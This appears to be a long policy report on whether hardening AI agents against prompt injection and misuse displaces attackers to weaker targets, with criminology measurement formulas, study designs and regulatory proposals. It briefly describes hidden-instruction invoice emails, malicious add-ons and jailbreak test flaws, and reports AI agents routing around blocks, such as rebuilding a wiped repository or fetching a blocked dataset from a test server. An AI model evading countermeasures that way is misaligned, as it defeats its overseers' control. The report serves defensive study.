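In the Takaichi case, OpenAI learned about a programme with thousands of fake accounts and over 100 tactics for harassing the Chinese government's critics because the user kept coming back. Its investigators traced the campaign's hashtag across several platforms and connected the user's claims with a website they had linked to an earlier Chinese operation. If the user had done this work on a private copy of Qwen, OpenAI would have seen none of it.

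How much this loss matters depends on what happens after detection. Imagine a fraudster who can cheat ten people a month with a closed chatbot, or eight a month with a weaker model that he runs himself. If the chatbot refuses him at once, he switches to the weaker model and cheats 192 people over two years. If the chatbot helps him and the developer's monitoring leads to his arrest after ten months, he cheats 100 people, so refusing him would have been worse. But if the developer just closes his account at that point instead, he switches to the weaker model and cheats another 112 people over the remaining fourteen months. That brings the total to 212, so refusing him at once would have been better.

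Developers mostly ban accounts and share what they learn with other companies, which is closer to the second outcome than the first. Letting a known fraudster continue in the hope of an arrest would also mean helping him harm people in the meantime. The objection that attackers may go elsewhere is therefore a weak reason to stop refusing their requests, though it does mean that developers shouldn't count every user who leaves as a success.

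Models that people run themselves aren't always private. The largest need far more computing power than most people own, so many offenders would have to rent it from a hosting company, which could look for abuse. But a fraudster who needs only an eight-billion-parameter model can run it on an ordinary gaming computer.

### Do attackers look for weak agents?

When an operator hardens an AI agent, the attacker needs a new victim rather than a new tool. None of the threat reports and security tests discussed so far tracked the same attackers before and after an operator hardened its agent, so they give no figure for the share of attacks displaced to compare with those for cars or payment cards. They do offer some indirect evidence on the narrower question of whether attackers choose weak agents in the first place.

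The most useful example is the fake invoices of October 2026, which went mostly to financial controllers. The sender seems to have chosen people by job title, without checking whether their companies had an agent or whether it was vulnerable. Since the same email could also fool a person, adding the hidden text took almost no extra effort and made sense even if very few agents would obey it.

If most such campaigns send the same email to many companies, hardening one company's agent will displace very little, because the others were already getting the email. But an email security firm can detect a mass campaign much more easily than a single message from an attacker who has studied one company for weeks, so the known examples may exaggerate how often attackers target many companies at once.

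The NCSC's account of the autumn's attacks is similar, although the targets were organisations in general rather than their AI agents. The hacking software searches exhaustively, costs little to run at scale and learns immediately from its failures. None of the weaknesses it exploited were new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC saw.

It follows that the victims were mostly organisations with poor security, but not that the attackers chose them for that reason. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies have left a password where anyone can find it. An attacker who tries all 1,000 will break into those 100, leaving the same list of victims as an attacker who identifies the 100 beforehand and attacks only them.

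If 50 of the 100 fixed the problem, the attacker who tries everyone would have no new targets to switch to, but a selective attacker with time for only 40 break-ins would still find 40 victims among the other 50.

Software that searches exhaustively makes attackers more likely to try every target. But as with the money mules, a later step such as negotiating a ransom may still force them to choose among the weak targets they find. Whether this happens is unclear from the NCSC's description.

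An attacker using software that learns from its failures can try many other ways into the same system, with little effort, before moving on to another. A burglar who meets a strong lock may go next door sooner, because trying another way in takes time and attracts attention. The NCSC says the automated attempts are easy to detect, at least for now, which gives an operator a chance to block them before one succeeds.

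Whether attackers turn to weaker systems also depends on how an attack reaches an agent. Many agents can install add-ons that give them new tools. An attacker who publishes an add-on with hidden instructions doesn't need to choose victims, because the attack reaches whoever installs it. A company that bans unvetted add-ons therefore protects itself without giving the attacker more time to attack others. By contrast, an attacker could scan the internet for agents that anyone can reach, see which ones accept commands from strangers, and start with the most valuable. Taking one of these agents offline would then move the attacker on to the next most valuable, unless he already planned to attack them all.

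The available evidence is somewhat more consistent with attackers trying every target than with attackers searching for weak agents, but it comes from a few campaigns that defenders happened to notice. It could also go out of date quickly. As long as few agents can make payments, adding hidden text to an email meant for people takes attackers little extra effort. Once many agents can make payments, attackers will have more reason to find out which ones are easy to fool.

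AI agents can also be the offenders. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes incidents that resemble displacement, in which agents took another route to a goal after finding the permitted one blocked.

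## How could anyone tell prevention from displacement?

After hardening its AI agent, a company can often show that a smaller share of test attacks succeeds, that its filter blocks thousands of attempts and that it loses less to fraud than companies without the filter. All of this could be true even if every thwarted attacker had moved on to attack another company. To find out whether they did, someone has to count the harm wherever they might have gone.

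### What an operator's own figures measure

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) breaks the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a success does. If 50 attackers each make 200 attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed and each success does $10,000 of damage, the annual damage is $1 million. An attack success rate measures only the chance of success at one deployment. Displaced attackers would make more attempts at other deployments, which that rate doesn't count.

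The number of attempts is also harder to estimate. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would change each factor for one kind of attack. Their answers varied far more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100% while the other factors have no upper limit. A tester can also estimate how often attacks succeed by attacking an agent 1,000 times in a laboratory, but can't find out how many criminals there are that way.

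Even as a measure of the chance that an attack succeeds, the rate depends heavily on how the test is run. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on an older Llama model, in which one scored 89% and the other 31%. The higher-scoring method had 392 tries at each harmful request and needed only one to work, while the other had a single try. If each try has a 1% chance of success, 392 tries will succeed at least once 98% of the time. So an operator that tested its agent with 392 tries per task last year and one this year could report a fall from 98% to 1% without changing the agent.

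The choice of test attacks matters too. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten requests in its political category would clearly break OpenAI's rules if a model complied. Answering such questions lowers a model's score for no good reason, and a developer that trains the model to refuse them can report a large improvement without hindering any criminal.

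Somebody also has to decide whether each attack worked, and it is usually another AI model that does this. The reported rate is then

reported rate = (share of real successes that the judge recognises × true rate) + (share of failures that it mistakes for successes × (1 − true rate))

Suppose half of the attacks on each of two agents actually succeed. A judge that recognises 90% of the successes against one agent but also counts 30% of the failures as successes will report a success rate of 60%. If the figures for the other agent are 76% and 16%, it will report 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, and the agents are equally secure. An update that changes only how an agent words its refusals could therefore change its reported rate.

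Counts of blocked attempts are also an unreliable measure of prevention. A sender who tries 1,000 versions of the same false invoice adds 1,000 to the count, but could have stolen the money only once. If the count falls from 10,000 a month to 1,000, the attackers may have left, or they may have found wording that the filter doesn't recognise.

### Counting incidents in three groups

Criminologists get round these problems by counting actual crimes in protected, catchment and control areas. For AI agents, group A would be the hardened deployments, group B the unprotected ones most likely to attract displaced attackers, and group C similar deployments that neither the hardening nor the displaced attackers reach. With 0 for the period before the hardening and 1 for an equally long period afterwards, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement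 and Diffusion* gives two measures:

total net effect = [A₀ × C₁/C₀ − A₁] + [B₀ × C₁/C₀ − B₁]

weighted displacement quotient = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

The net effect is the number of incidents prevented in A and B together, assuming that both would have followed C's trend without the hardening. The quotient compares the change in B with the change in A. After a successful measure, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Use and Interpretation of Coefficients to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*, a positive quotient indicates diffusion of benefits. A quotient between 0 and −1 indicates partial displacement, and one below −1 means displacement has more than cancelled the gains.

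Suppose successful attacks fall from 400 to 200 in group A and rise from 300 to 360 in group B and from 500 to 550 in group C.

| Group | Before | After | Expected after, given the 10% rise in C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (hardened) | 400 | 200 | 440 | −240 |
| B (catchment) | 300 | 360 | 330 | +30 |
| C (control) | 500 | 550 | 550 | 0 |

The hardening prevented 240 incidents in A, but B had 30 more than expected, so the net effect is 210 incidents prevented. The quotient is 30 ÷ −240, or −0.125, which is the displacement share with its sign reversed. Half of the rise in B came from a general increase in incidents rather than displacement.

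If incidents in B had risen to 600 instead, B would have had 270 more than expected. The net effect would then be −30 and the quotient −1.125, so the hardening would have left the two groups worse off overall.

Simply comparing protected with unprotected companies counts displaced attacks as a benefit of protection, a problem Gonzalez-Navarro had to avoid in the Mexican Lojack study. When incidents in B double to 600, an analyst who uses B as the baseline would expect 800 in A and conclude that hardening prevented 600, although it actually added 30. The more attacks move to B, the more this comparison overstates the benefit. Companies that buy protection may also be more careful in other ways, which would exaggerate the benefit even if no attackers switched targets.

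### Allowing for chance

Neither formula shows whether chance could have produced the result. The quotient is particularly unreliable when the hardening has achieved little, because it divides by a number close to zero. If the hardening had prevented only ten incidents in A and B still had 30 more than expected, the quotient would be −3, which would make the hardening look seriously harmful even though ordinary month-to-month variation could easily explain both numbers.

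*A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions* (Wheeler and Ratcliffe, 2018) uses subtraction instead and gives the catchment group its own control group. The statistic is the change in A minus the change in A's control, plus the change in B minus the change in B's control. If incidents occur independently, the standard error is roughly the square root of the sum of all eight counts.

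In the worked example, suppose incidents rise from 400 to 440 in A's control and from 300 to 330 in B's. The statistic is again 210 incidents prevented, with a standard error of 52 and a 95% confidence interval from about 108 to 312, so the hardening clearly helped. But the estimate of 30 extra incidents in B has a standard error of 36, so it is compatible with anything from 40 fewer incidents to 100 more, or a displacement share from about −0.17 to 0.42. The study would need roughly six times as many incidents to distinguish a share of 0.125 from zero.

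The same difficulty arose in a real project in a deprived neighbourhood in Lancashire, England, where police and their partners improved lighting and fencing, enforced tenancy rules and worked with young people. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the neighbourhood and from 178 to 157 in the surrounding area, but rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Illustration of the Use of the GE, NE, WDQ, and TNE* calculates a quotient of 0.411 and about 131 crimes prevented, and calls the diffusion of benefits very favourable.

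Wheeler and Ratcliffe reuse these figures and, for illustration, invent a control area for the surrounding area. Crimes in this control fall from 150 to 140. The project's overall effect is still statistically significant. But crimes in the surrounding area then fell by only 11 more than in its control, with a standard error of 25, so there would be no good evidence that benefits had spread.

Attacks on AI agents would be even less predictable because one campaign can cause many incidents at once. If successful attacks came in batches of ten, the standard errors would be about three times as large.

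### What makes AI agents harder to study

Most studies of street crime draw the catchment area around the protected one, but physical distance doesn't limit an attacker searching the internet. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* recommends choosing a catchment area that offenders have a logical reason to turn to, that is in proportion to the protected area, and that other measures don't affect. For a hardened email agent, a logical choice would be companies that use the same agent and appear in the same business directories, since an attacker could reuse both the text of the attack and the list of targets.

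If the group included every company with an email agent, ordinary variation would hide the displaced attacks, just as it hides displaced crime when criminologists search too wide an area. Sixty extra attacks stand out in a group that normally has 300, but not in one that normally has 30,000. It would be better to choose a narrow group and a wider one before the hardening begins, and to report both.

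A control group that displaced attackers can't reach may not exist. The best candidates are companies separated from the hardened ones by a barrier other than distance, such as a different language or payment system. But language is a weaker barrier than it was, because attackers can use a chatbot to translate a fake invoice.

Displacement looks smaller than it is if some of the displaced attacks hit the control group. Suppose another 50 do so in the worked example, raising the control group's count from 550 to 600. The background trend then appears to be 20%, which raises the expected counts to 480 incidents in A and 360 in B. The formulas then give a net effect of 280 and a quotient of zero. The true net effect is 160, because 80 of the 240 attacks prevented in A happened elsewhere.

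Counting incidents also treats them as equally harmful. If each of the 240 incidents prevented in A would have cost $2,000 and each of the 30 extra incidents in B cost $20,000, the hardening saved $480,000 but caused $600,000 in losses. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing accepts harm, severity and financial cost as measures alongside counts. Total losses are a better measure of whether society gained, but a single theft of several million dollars can outweigh hundreds of ordinary frauds. A study should therefore report both counts and losses, and show whether the result depends on one or two large cases.

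Changes in detection may be the most serious problem. Hardening often includes better logging, so the protected company notices attacks it used to miss. If it noticed half of 800 successful attacks before hardening and 80% of 250 afterwards, recorded attacks would fall from 400 to 200, or 50%, when the real fall was 69%. Companies in the catchment group may also look harder once they hear about the attacks. If their detection rate rose from 50% to 60%, that alone would raise recorded incidents from 300 to 360, which is B's entire increase in the worked example.

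Even specialists miss a lot at first. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Anthropic's initial search of its records missed one of four incidents in which its models reached real systems during security tests. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company's first automated scan found only a quarter of the exposed passwords and keys that a later analysis recovered. An ordinary business may never find out that its agent forwarded a file to a stranger.

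### A study that could work

An email security provider is well placed to study displacement because it protects many companies and controls when each gets a new filter. It could avoid needing a perfect control group by giving the filter to different proportions of companies in different markets. A market here is a group of companies that the same attackers would treat as alternatives, such as law firms in one country.

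Suppose the provider has 4,000 customers in 40 markets of 100 companies each. It randomly assigns each market to have none, a quarter, half or three-quarters of its companies protected initially, then randomly chooses which companies those are. The table shows what the provider would find if an unprotected market had ten successful attacks a year, the filter cut a company's own risk by 80%, and half of the prevented attacks moved to unprotected companies in the same market.

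| Share protected | Successful attacks per 100 protected companies | Successful attacks per 100 unprotected companies | Total in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10 | 10 |
| 25% | 2 | 11.3 | 9 |
| 50% | 2 | 14 | 8 |
| 75% | 2 | 22 | 7 |

In markets where 75% of companies have the filter, total attacks are 30% lower than in markets with no protection. They would have been 60% lower without displacement. Comparing protected and unprotected companies within the 75% markets would make the filter appear to prevent 91% of attacks. The rising attack rate among unprotected companies is the evidence of displacement, whereas a falling rate would be evidence of diffusion. The rate might also stay flat and then drop suddenly, because attackers with another source of income may leave a market only when enough of it is protected.

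Displacement is easiest to detect in the markets with the most protection. Ten markets with 75% of companies protected contain 250 unprotected companies, which would suffer about 55 successful attacks with this much displacement and 25 with none. Ten markets with 25% protected contain 750 unprotected companies, which would suffer about 85 with displacement and 75 without, a difference that chance could easily produce. If successful attacks were ten times rarer, the provider would need about ten times as many companies to detect displacement equally well.

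Leaving customers unprotected for the sake of research would be hard to justify, but a staggered rollout only delays protection for some of them. Every few months, the provider could raise the share of customers with the filter in randomly chosen markets, until all customers have it. It would have to keep each share unchanged long enough for attackers to notice and respond, and it should commit in advance to speeding up the rollout if losses among the waiting companies rise sharply.

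In Bogotá, Blattman and colleagues used the lottery that had assigned the patrols to estimate how likely their results were to arise by chance. The same method would suit this study because one campaign may hit a whole market, so companies in the same market aren't independent. For a cleaner test, the provider could decide before the lottery which companies in each market will get the filter last. Until then, their own protection would stay the same while the share of companies around them with the filter changed. If there is no displacement or diffusion, their losses shouldn't depend on how the lottery turned out.

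### Decoys, claims and shared records

Decoy agents would solve part of the detection problem. The provider could set up ten fictitious companies in each market, give half of them the new filter and connect all of them to payment systems that move no real money. Because the decoys record every attack in the same way throughout the study, a rise in attacks on them can't come from better detection. Researchers already use decoy machines to count denial-of-service attacks, as Vu and colleagues did in their study of booters.

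Comparing decoys with and without the filter also helps show what kind of attacker is involved. If the same hidden text reaches all ten decoys within an hour, the sender is probably attacking everyone, and hardening will displace few attacks. If attackers send a few harmless test messages to every decoy and then concentrate on the five without the filter, they are choosing targets based on their defences. But a fictitious company has no history or real customers, so decoys will mostly miss attackers who study their victims closely.

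Attackers may also leave the study's markets altogether, or move from its heavily protected markets to its unprotected ones. Moves within the study raise attacks in the markets that serve as the baseline, so displacement looks smaller than it is. Some decoys should therefore be in countries and industries where the provider has no customers.

Decoys can't lose real money, so the study also needs records of losses. Insurers hold claims from many companies, with dates and amounts, and often ask applicants what security they use. The studies of Hyundai and Kia thefts relied on pooled insurance claims. But claims leave out companies without insurance and losses too small to claim for. If an insurer starts to require the filter, its customers will no longer be typical of other companies. Bank records of fraudulent payments would fill some of these gaps if investigators noted whether an AI agent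 had made the payment.

None of this shows where a particular attacker went. To find out, email providers, AI developers and banks would have to compare traces that attackers carry from one place to another, such as bank accounts, web domains and distinctive wording. They would also need the date each of them first saw a trace, to avoid the ambiguity of the A2Z influence operation.

Shared records will still miss some attackers, but the overlap between two sets of records gives a rough idea of how many. Suppose a provider blocks many campaigns, and over the next three months one partner sees 40 of them elsewhere, another sees 30, and 12 appear in both partners' records. The standard estimate of the number that continued is 40 × 30 ÷ 12, or 100, although the partners together saw only 58. This assumes that a campaign seen by one partner is no more or less likely to be seen by the other. If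 the stealthiest campaigns escape both, the true number is higher.

### Studying misuse

When the AI system is the tool, the catchment group consists of other tools, including private models whose misuse nobody can count. It makes more sense to count the crimes themselves, such as all invoice frauds in a country, whatever tool the criminals used. But one developer's new safeguard is unlikely to have a visible effect on a national total.

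A developer could still run a useful experiment without helping criminals. It would refuse every request for help with fraud, but add a warning about the law, like the one in the NCA's adverts, to a randomly chosen half of the refusals. Cooperating developers could then check how many people from each half later asked them for the same thing. If fewer of those who saw the warning did so, that would suggest it had put some of them off. But the warning might also have sent them to private models, so the developers would learn more if banks could match some of the same people to fraud reports.

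### Judging a single operation

Researchers can't randomly assign which ransomware groups the police disrupt, so they have to assess such operations one at a time. Smeets, MacColl and colleagues offer a framework for doing so in *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, published jointly by Virtual Routes and the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The framework grades an intervention on its severity, its scope, its longevity and reversibility, and its signalling value. The paper illustrates these criteria with operations against REvil, Emotet, Hive and LockBit. It also separates effects on the targeted group from effects on the wider criminal ecosystem, and warns against mistaking publicity for impact.

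That separation is the framework's most useful contribution to studying displacement, because the victim lists Meurs and colleagues used can't show affiliates moving between groups. SC Media, a trade publication, reported that Qilin listed few victims at first, but that the number began to rise after the disruption of BlackCat and almost doubled in February 2024 as police took down LockBit's servers.

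The framework's dimensions also fit AI hardening reasonably well. Severity would correspond to how much less an attacker earns, scope to how many deployments have the defence, and longevity to how soon attackers find a way round it. Signalling would cover what other attackers conclude about the defence, since diffusion of benefits often begins with those conclusions. Grades on these dimensions can't replace the net effect, because "high severity, limited scope" doesn't show whether total harm fell. But the net-effect formulas compare one period before the defence with one period after, so they can miss a benefit that fades. Calculating the net effect every three months would address that.

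### Displacement accounting

Lemieux and Abouzeid recommend "displacement accounting after every countermeasure". They are writing about AI agents that break rules on their own, not about human attackers. In one of their cases, agents at OpenAI had been using a software repository as a message board. The company wiped it, and the agents rebuilt it four days later. In another, a website's security service blocked an agent from downloading a public dataset, and the agent got the same file from the website owner's test server. Anyone who checked only the log of attempts to reach the main website would have counted the block as a success.

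Displacement is much easier to measure with AI agents than with crime, because a developer can run the same agent on the same task with and without the countermeasure, and a criminologist can't do that with an offender. Suppose that in 100 runs without a block, agents probe a website 20 times. In 100 runs with the block, they probe it twice but try nine times to get in through another server. The displacement share is those nine attempts divided by the 18 fewer probes, or 0.5. The developer does have to record every route the agent takes, including routes that nobody thought to forbid.

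When the attackers are human, a report on the effects of hardening would have to state what is unknown. After hardening its agent, an operator might report that it prevented 240 incidents on its own systems, that similar companies that share their data had 30 more incidents than expected, and that it has no information about the rest of the internet. That would be more honest than reporting only the 240, and it would show which data to look for next.

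### Who holds the data

Most of the necessary records already existed in some form in 2026, but different organisations held them and few outsiders could see them.

| Records | Holder | What they show | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused requests and closed accounts | AI developers | Attempts at misuse, and some returning users | People who switch to other or private models |
| Emails with hidden instructions | Email and security companies | Attempts, their dates and their recipients | Whether an agent obeyed |
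| Logs of agents' actions | Operators and their suppliers | Whether an attack worked at one company | What the attacker did next |
| Fraudulent payments | Banks, with national totals from bodies such as UK Finance | Losses by type of fraud | Often, whether AI played any part |
| Insurance claims | Insurers | Losses by company | Small and uninsured losses |
| Ransomware leak sites | Anyone who collects them | Victims across many groups | Most victims who paid |
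| Test attacks | Developers, AISI and Gray Swan | The chance of success under test conditions | How real attackers choose targets |

Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that a company that runs an AI system also controls the record of what went wrong, how it labels incidents and when it publishes them. Most companies disclose incidents without saying how many runs ended safely, so nobody can calculate an incident rate. AISI published both figures for a security evaluation in July 2026, in which ten of 122 runs included actions it had not authorized. Legal duties to report cover only some serious incidents.

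Outsiders can sometimes build their own record. Transluce, an independent laboratory, searched public records of website scans and found AI agents probing data providers as early as March 2026, two months before the earliest previously known activity. Outsiders might be able to search in a similar way for hidden instructions on public web pages, which anyone can collect, but not for those in private email.

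No single organisation has all the data the study needs. An email security provider comes closest, because it knows which customers have the filter and sees attacks on all of them. It could start by checking its existing logs to see whether attacks on unprotected customers rose faster in markets where many others had already bought protection. Without a lottery, this would be weak evidence, because companies tend to buy filters where attacks are already increasing. The logs would also miss fraud by attackers who gave up on email and phoned the financial controller instead, which would appear only in the bank's records.

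## What should governments, AI companies and operators do differently?

An operator that hardens its agent removes one of an attacker's options but leaves the others. Governments and AI companies can change many of those options at once, so it makes sense to judge their policies by what attackers can still do.

### Should a single operator still harden its agent?

In most cases, a company should harden its AI deployment. In the proposed study's market of 100 similar companies, an unprotected company suffers 0.1 successful attacks a year, a filter prevents 80% of them, and half of the prevented attacks move to other companies. If each attack costs its victim $10,000, a company that buys the filter saves $800 a year and the other companies together lose $400. Total harm falls by $400 a year, so the purchase benefits society if the filter costs less than that.

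The answer changes if displaced attacks do more damage. If each one hits a clinic and costs $30,000, the other victims lose $1,200 and total harm rises by $400.

Even then, leaving the agent weak would be a poor way to protect the clinics. The company owes its own customers some care, and the money stolen from it would help pay for the next attack. The company would do better to choose defences that displace fewer attacks. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, explains that nobody yet knows how to secure an agent completely, so current best practice is to assume the model will misbehave and limit the damage it can do. A payment cap does this, and it should displace fewer attacks because attackers can't easily see from outside which agents have one.

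The company should also report the attack to its supplier. In the first example, the filter displaces 0.04 attacks a year. The supplier's repairs would offset that if they prevented one attack elsewhere every 25 years for each company that reports.

### When partial adoption leaves others worse off

As more companies buy the filter, the displaced attacks fall on fewer unprotected companies. The table shows how this affects the next company's decision whether to buy the filter.

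| Companies protected | Successful attacks a year in the market | Yearly saving for the next company to buy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $800 |
| 25 | 9 | $930 |
| 50 | 8 | $1,200 |
| 75 | 7 | $2,000 |
| 100 | 2 | – |

If 75 of 100 companies are protected, the risk to the other 25 more than doubles when attackers can recognise them and have time to attack them, even though total attacks fall. A hidden filter might protect everyone, as the hidden car tracker Lojack seems to have done.

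Displacement can also push companies into buying protection that costs them more in total than the fraud it prevents. If the filter costs $1,000 a year, no company gains by buying it first. Once a third of the market has it, though, the next company breaks even, and after that every purchase makes the filter more attractive to the rest. Eventually all 100 companies buy it, spending $100,000 a year to prevent $80,000 of fraud. At $500 each, they would spend $50,000 to prevent the same fraud, which would be worthwhile.

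The last filters installed in a market prevent the most attacks, because displaced attackers then have no unprotected company to turn to. The first 25 filters prevent one attack a year in total, while the last 25 prevent five. A government that can pay for 100 filters would prevent four attacks a year by putting 25 in each of four markets, but eight by protecting every company in one market. That advantage depends on attackers staying in their market. If half of the attacks prevented in the fully protected market moved to another, both plans would prevent four.

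### Protection by default

The surest way to avoid partial adoption is to build protection into parts that many agents share. A developer can train the model to ignore planted instructions. The software around the model can have payments off by default until the operator sets a limit. An add-on store can check its listings for hidden instructions and withdraw a bad add-on from every agent that installed it. Attackers then can't find an easier victim among the product's other users, except those who have turned the protection off.

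Connection standards, which govern how agents communicate with other systems, can help in a similar way. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) propose that agents carry persistent, verifiable identifiers when they deal with critical infrastructure. They want governments and companies to agree on a common standard before incompatible ones are widely adopted. Criminals won't identify their agents voluntarily, so the scheme would protect operators that turn unidentified agents away and might send attackers to operators that accept them.

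The clearest legal example is the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act. It requires manufacturers to design, update and maintain devices and software in ways that protect users, according to the European Commission's official guide, *Cyber Resilience Act*. Most of these duties are not yet in force. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) dates full implementation to December 2027.

The EU's AI Act applies to the models themselves. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that developers of general-purpose models must document them for the companies that build on them. Developers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks, including cyberattacks. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026),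 the office can demand access to a model, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

When companies share the same protection, an attacker who beats it can attack all of them. Suppose 100 companies each use a different filter, and attackers beat five of the filters in a year, which makes five victims. If all 100 use the same filter, attackers have more reason to work on it, so suppose they have a 30% chance of beating it that year. If they can then rob ten companies a day and the supplier repairs the filter within a day, the average is three victims a year. If the repair takes ten days, the average is 30.

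A shared filter is safer only if its supplier notices and fixes failures quickly. Operators should keep at least one limit that doesn't depend on the filter, such as a payment cap, in case the supplier is slow.

### Minimum standards for every deployment

An operator can undo good defaults by giving its agent a bank login and no spending limit. A minimum standard would rule that out, for instance by requiring an independent check before any agent pays a new account. Attackers could still look for the weakest operator, but even that operator would have some protection.

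The standard should cover what a hijacked agent can do as well as how often attempts to hijack it succeed. In the earlier example, where each attempt cost two cents, an agent was well worth attacking even when only 1% of attempts succeeded.

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems come closest to such a standard, but an ordinary invoice agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk. The European Commission reports that a later law, the AI Omnibus, postponed those rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

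In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still working on terminology. On 9 November 2026 it published a draft report that classifies attacks on AI agents and the measures against them, open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). The draft imposes no duties but is meant to inform later standards, which will need agreed terms before anyone can check whether an operator complies.

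A minimum standard would cost small operators the largest share of their revenue. A $10,000 yearly assessment is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 million in sales, but 5% for one with $200,000. Some small firms would stop using agents, and others would ignore the rule. The law could let them comply by using an approved product with its default settings. Suppliers would then do most of the work, and they can spread the cost over thousands of customers.

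A national standard may also move attacks to other countries. Operator rules are especially prone to this, since a French rule about payment checks doesn't protect a company in Brazil. Product rules can reach further. The Cyber Resilience Act covers any manufacturer that sells in the EU, and De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, notes that the AI Act applies whenever a developer makes a model available there. A supplier could still sell a weaker version elsewhere, but maintaining two versions costs money.

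### Help for weakly defended operators

Small firms, hospitals and volunteer-run software projects are likely targets for displaced attackers, and many can't afford a security team. Helping these organizations with security makes switching targets less rewarding for attackers.

The most common form of help is advice. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued guidance in December 2026 for government agencies and critical infrastructure facing AI-driven attacks. Such guidance is free to read, but a small hospital may have nobody on duty at night to shut down a hijacked agent. A service that shuts down the agent for the hospital would help more than further guidance.

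The law can also add to the work of people who maintain open-source software. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes the reporting duties of open-source software stewards, the organisations that support these projects. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, they must report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to the extent that they take part in development. Their reports could protect everyone who uses the software, so governments have good reason to pay for some of the work.

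Taxpayers may object to buying security for businesses that neglected it. The objection has some force, because in the market with 75 protected companies, a $1,000 filter would save each unprotected company $2,000, so those that can afford one should buy it themselves. Public money is better spent on operators that lack the cash or expertise, or whose patients and users would suffer most of the harm. Governments should favour operators whose competitors are already protected, because each additional filter prevents the most attacks there.

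### Sharing attack data

When one company's agent encounters a new attack, the company can make the attack useless against others by warning them quickly. The attacker then has to develop a new attack before moving to another target. Developers could also warn one another about banned accounts, so that a fraudster banned from one chatbot has more trouble using the next.

Any single company may see only part of an attack. Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention a case discovered in February 2026, in which attackers used OpenAI's models together with Claude to break into Mexican government bodies and water utilities. They propose two measures, neither yet in place: a common format for security alerts about agents, and an international Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange to combine signals from model developers, cloud companies and others.

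EU law already requires some reporting. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The national response team that receives a report normally passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is sold. Markovic (2026) confirms in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the reporting system is running.

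It's unclear how these rules apply to prompt injection. A hidden instruction that fools an agent may exploit a flaw that the supplier can fix, or only the general unreliability of language models. Suppliers may disagree about whether that unreliability counts as a vulnerability. This duty also doesn't require suppliers to report attacks that a filter blocks, though other companies would benefit from knowing about them.

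The AI Act separately requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) describes a similar duty for high-risk systems, but that duty will have little practical effect until the postponed rules apply. An $88,000 invoice fraud is probably too small to count as a serious incident under either duty.

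Quick alerts are most useful against selective attackers, who are also the most likely to move. If an attacker spends a week on each of ten victims, an alert after the first attack can stop the rest, provided it leads the other nine to install a fix within days. But an attacker who sends the same text to 1,000 companies in an hour has finished before a 24-hour deadline expires.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, extends the idea internationally. In the host government's text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories call quick results on incident reporting urgent but set no deadlines. The full text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to information sharing and early warning in general terms. They agreed only to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

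That page lists nine states and nine companies as signatories, including Britain, France, Japan, OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Companies can share warnings without the Call. But a fraudster banned by OpenAI could turn to Google's models, and the Call would not oblige Google to act on a warning about him.

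Sharing the names of banned users would threaten privacy. It could also spread mistakes: if developers ban 10,000 accounts and 1% of the bans are wrong, 100 innocent people could lose access to every major chatbot. These risks are much smaller if companies share attack texts, web domains and bank account numbers used in fraud instead of names and conversations. A company that finds a match should investigate rather than ban the user automatically, and the user should have a right to appeal.

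Competition law raises another difficulty, because rivals that jointly decide whom to serve may look like a cartel. An independent body could hold the data while each company decides for itself whom to serve. Governments could also publish guidance on what companies may share.

### Disrupting attackers and resellers

Unlike hardening, which protects particular targets, disruption removes something that attackers need for all of them. The illegal resellers of AI access that the NCSC described are good candidates for disruption because they undo other defences. A fraudster banned by a developer can keep using its models through a reseller's account.

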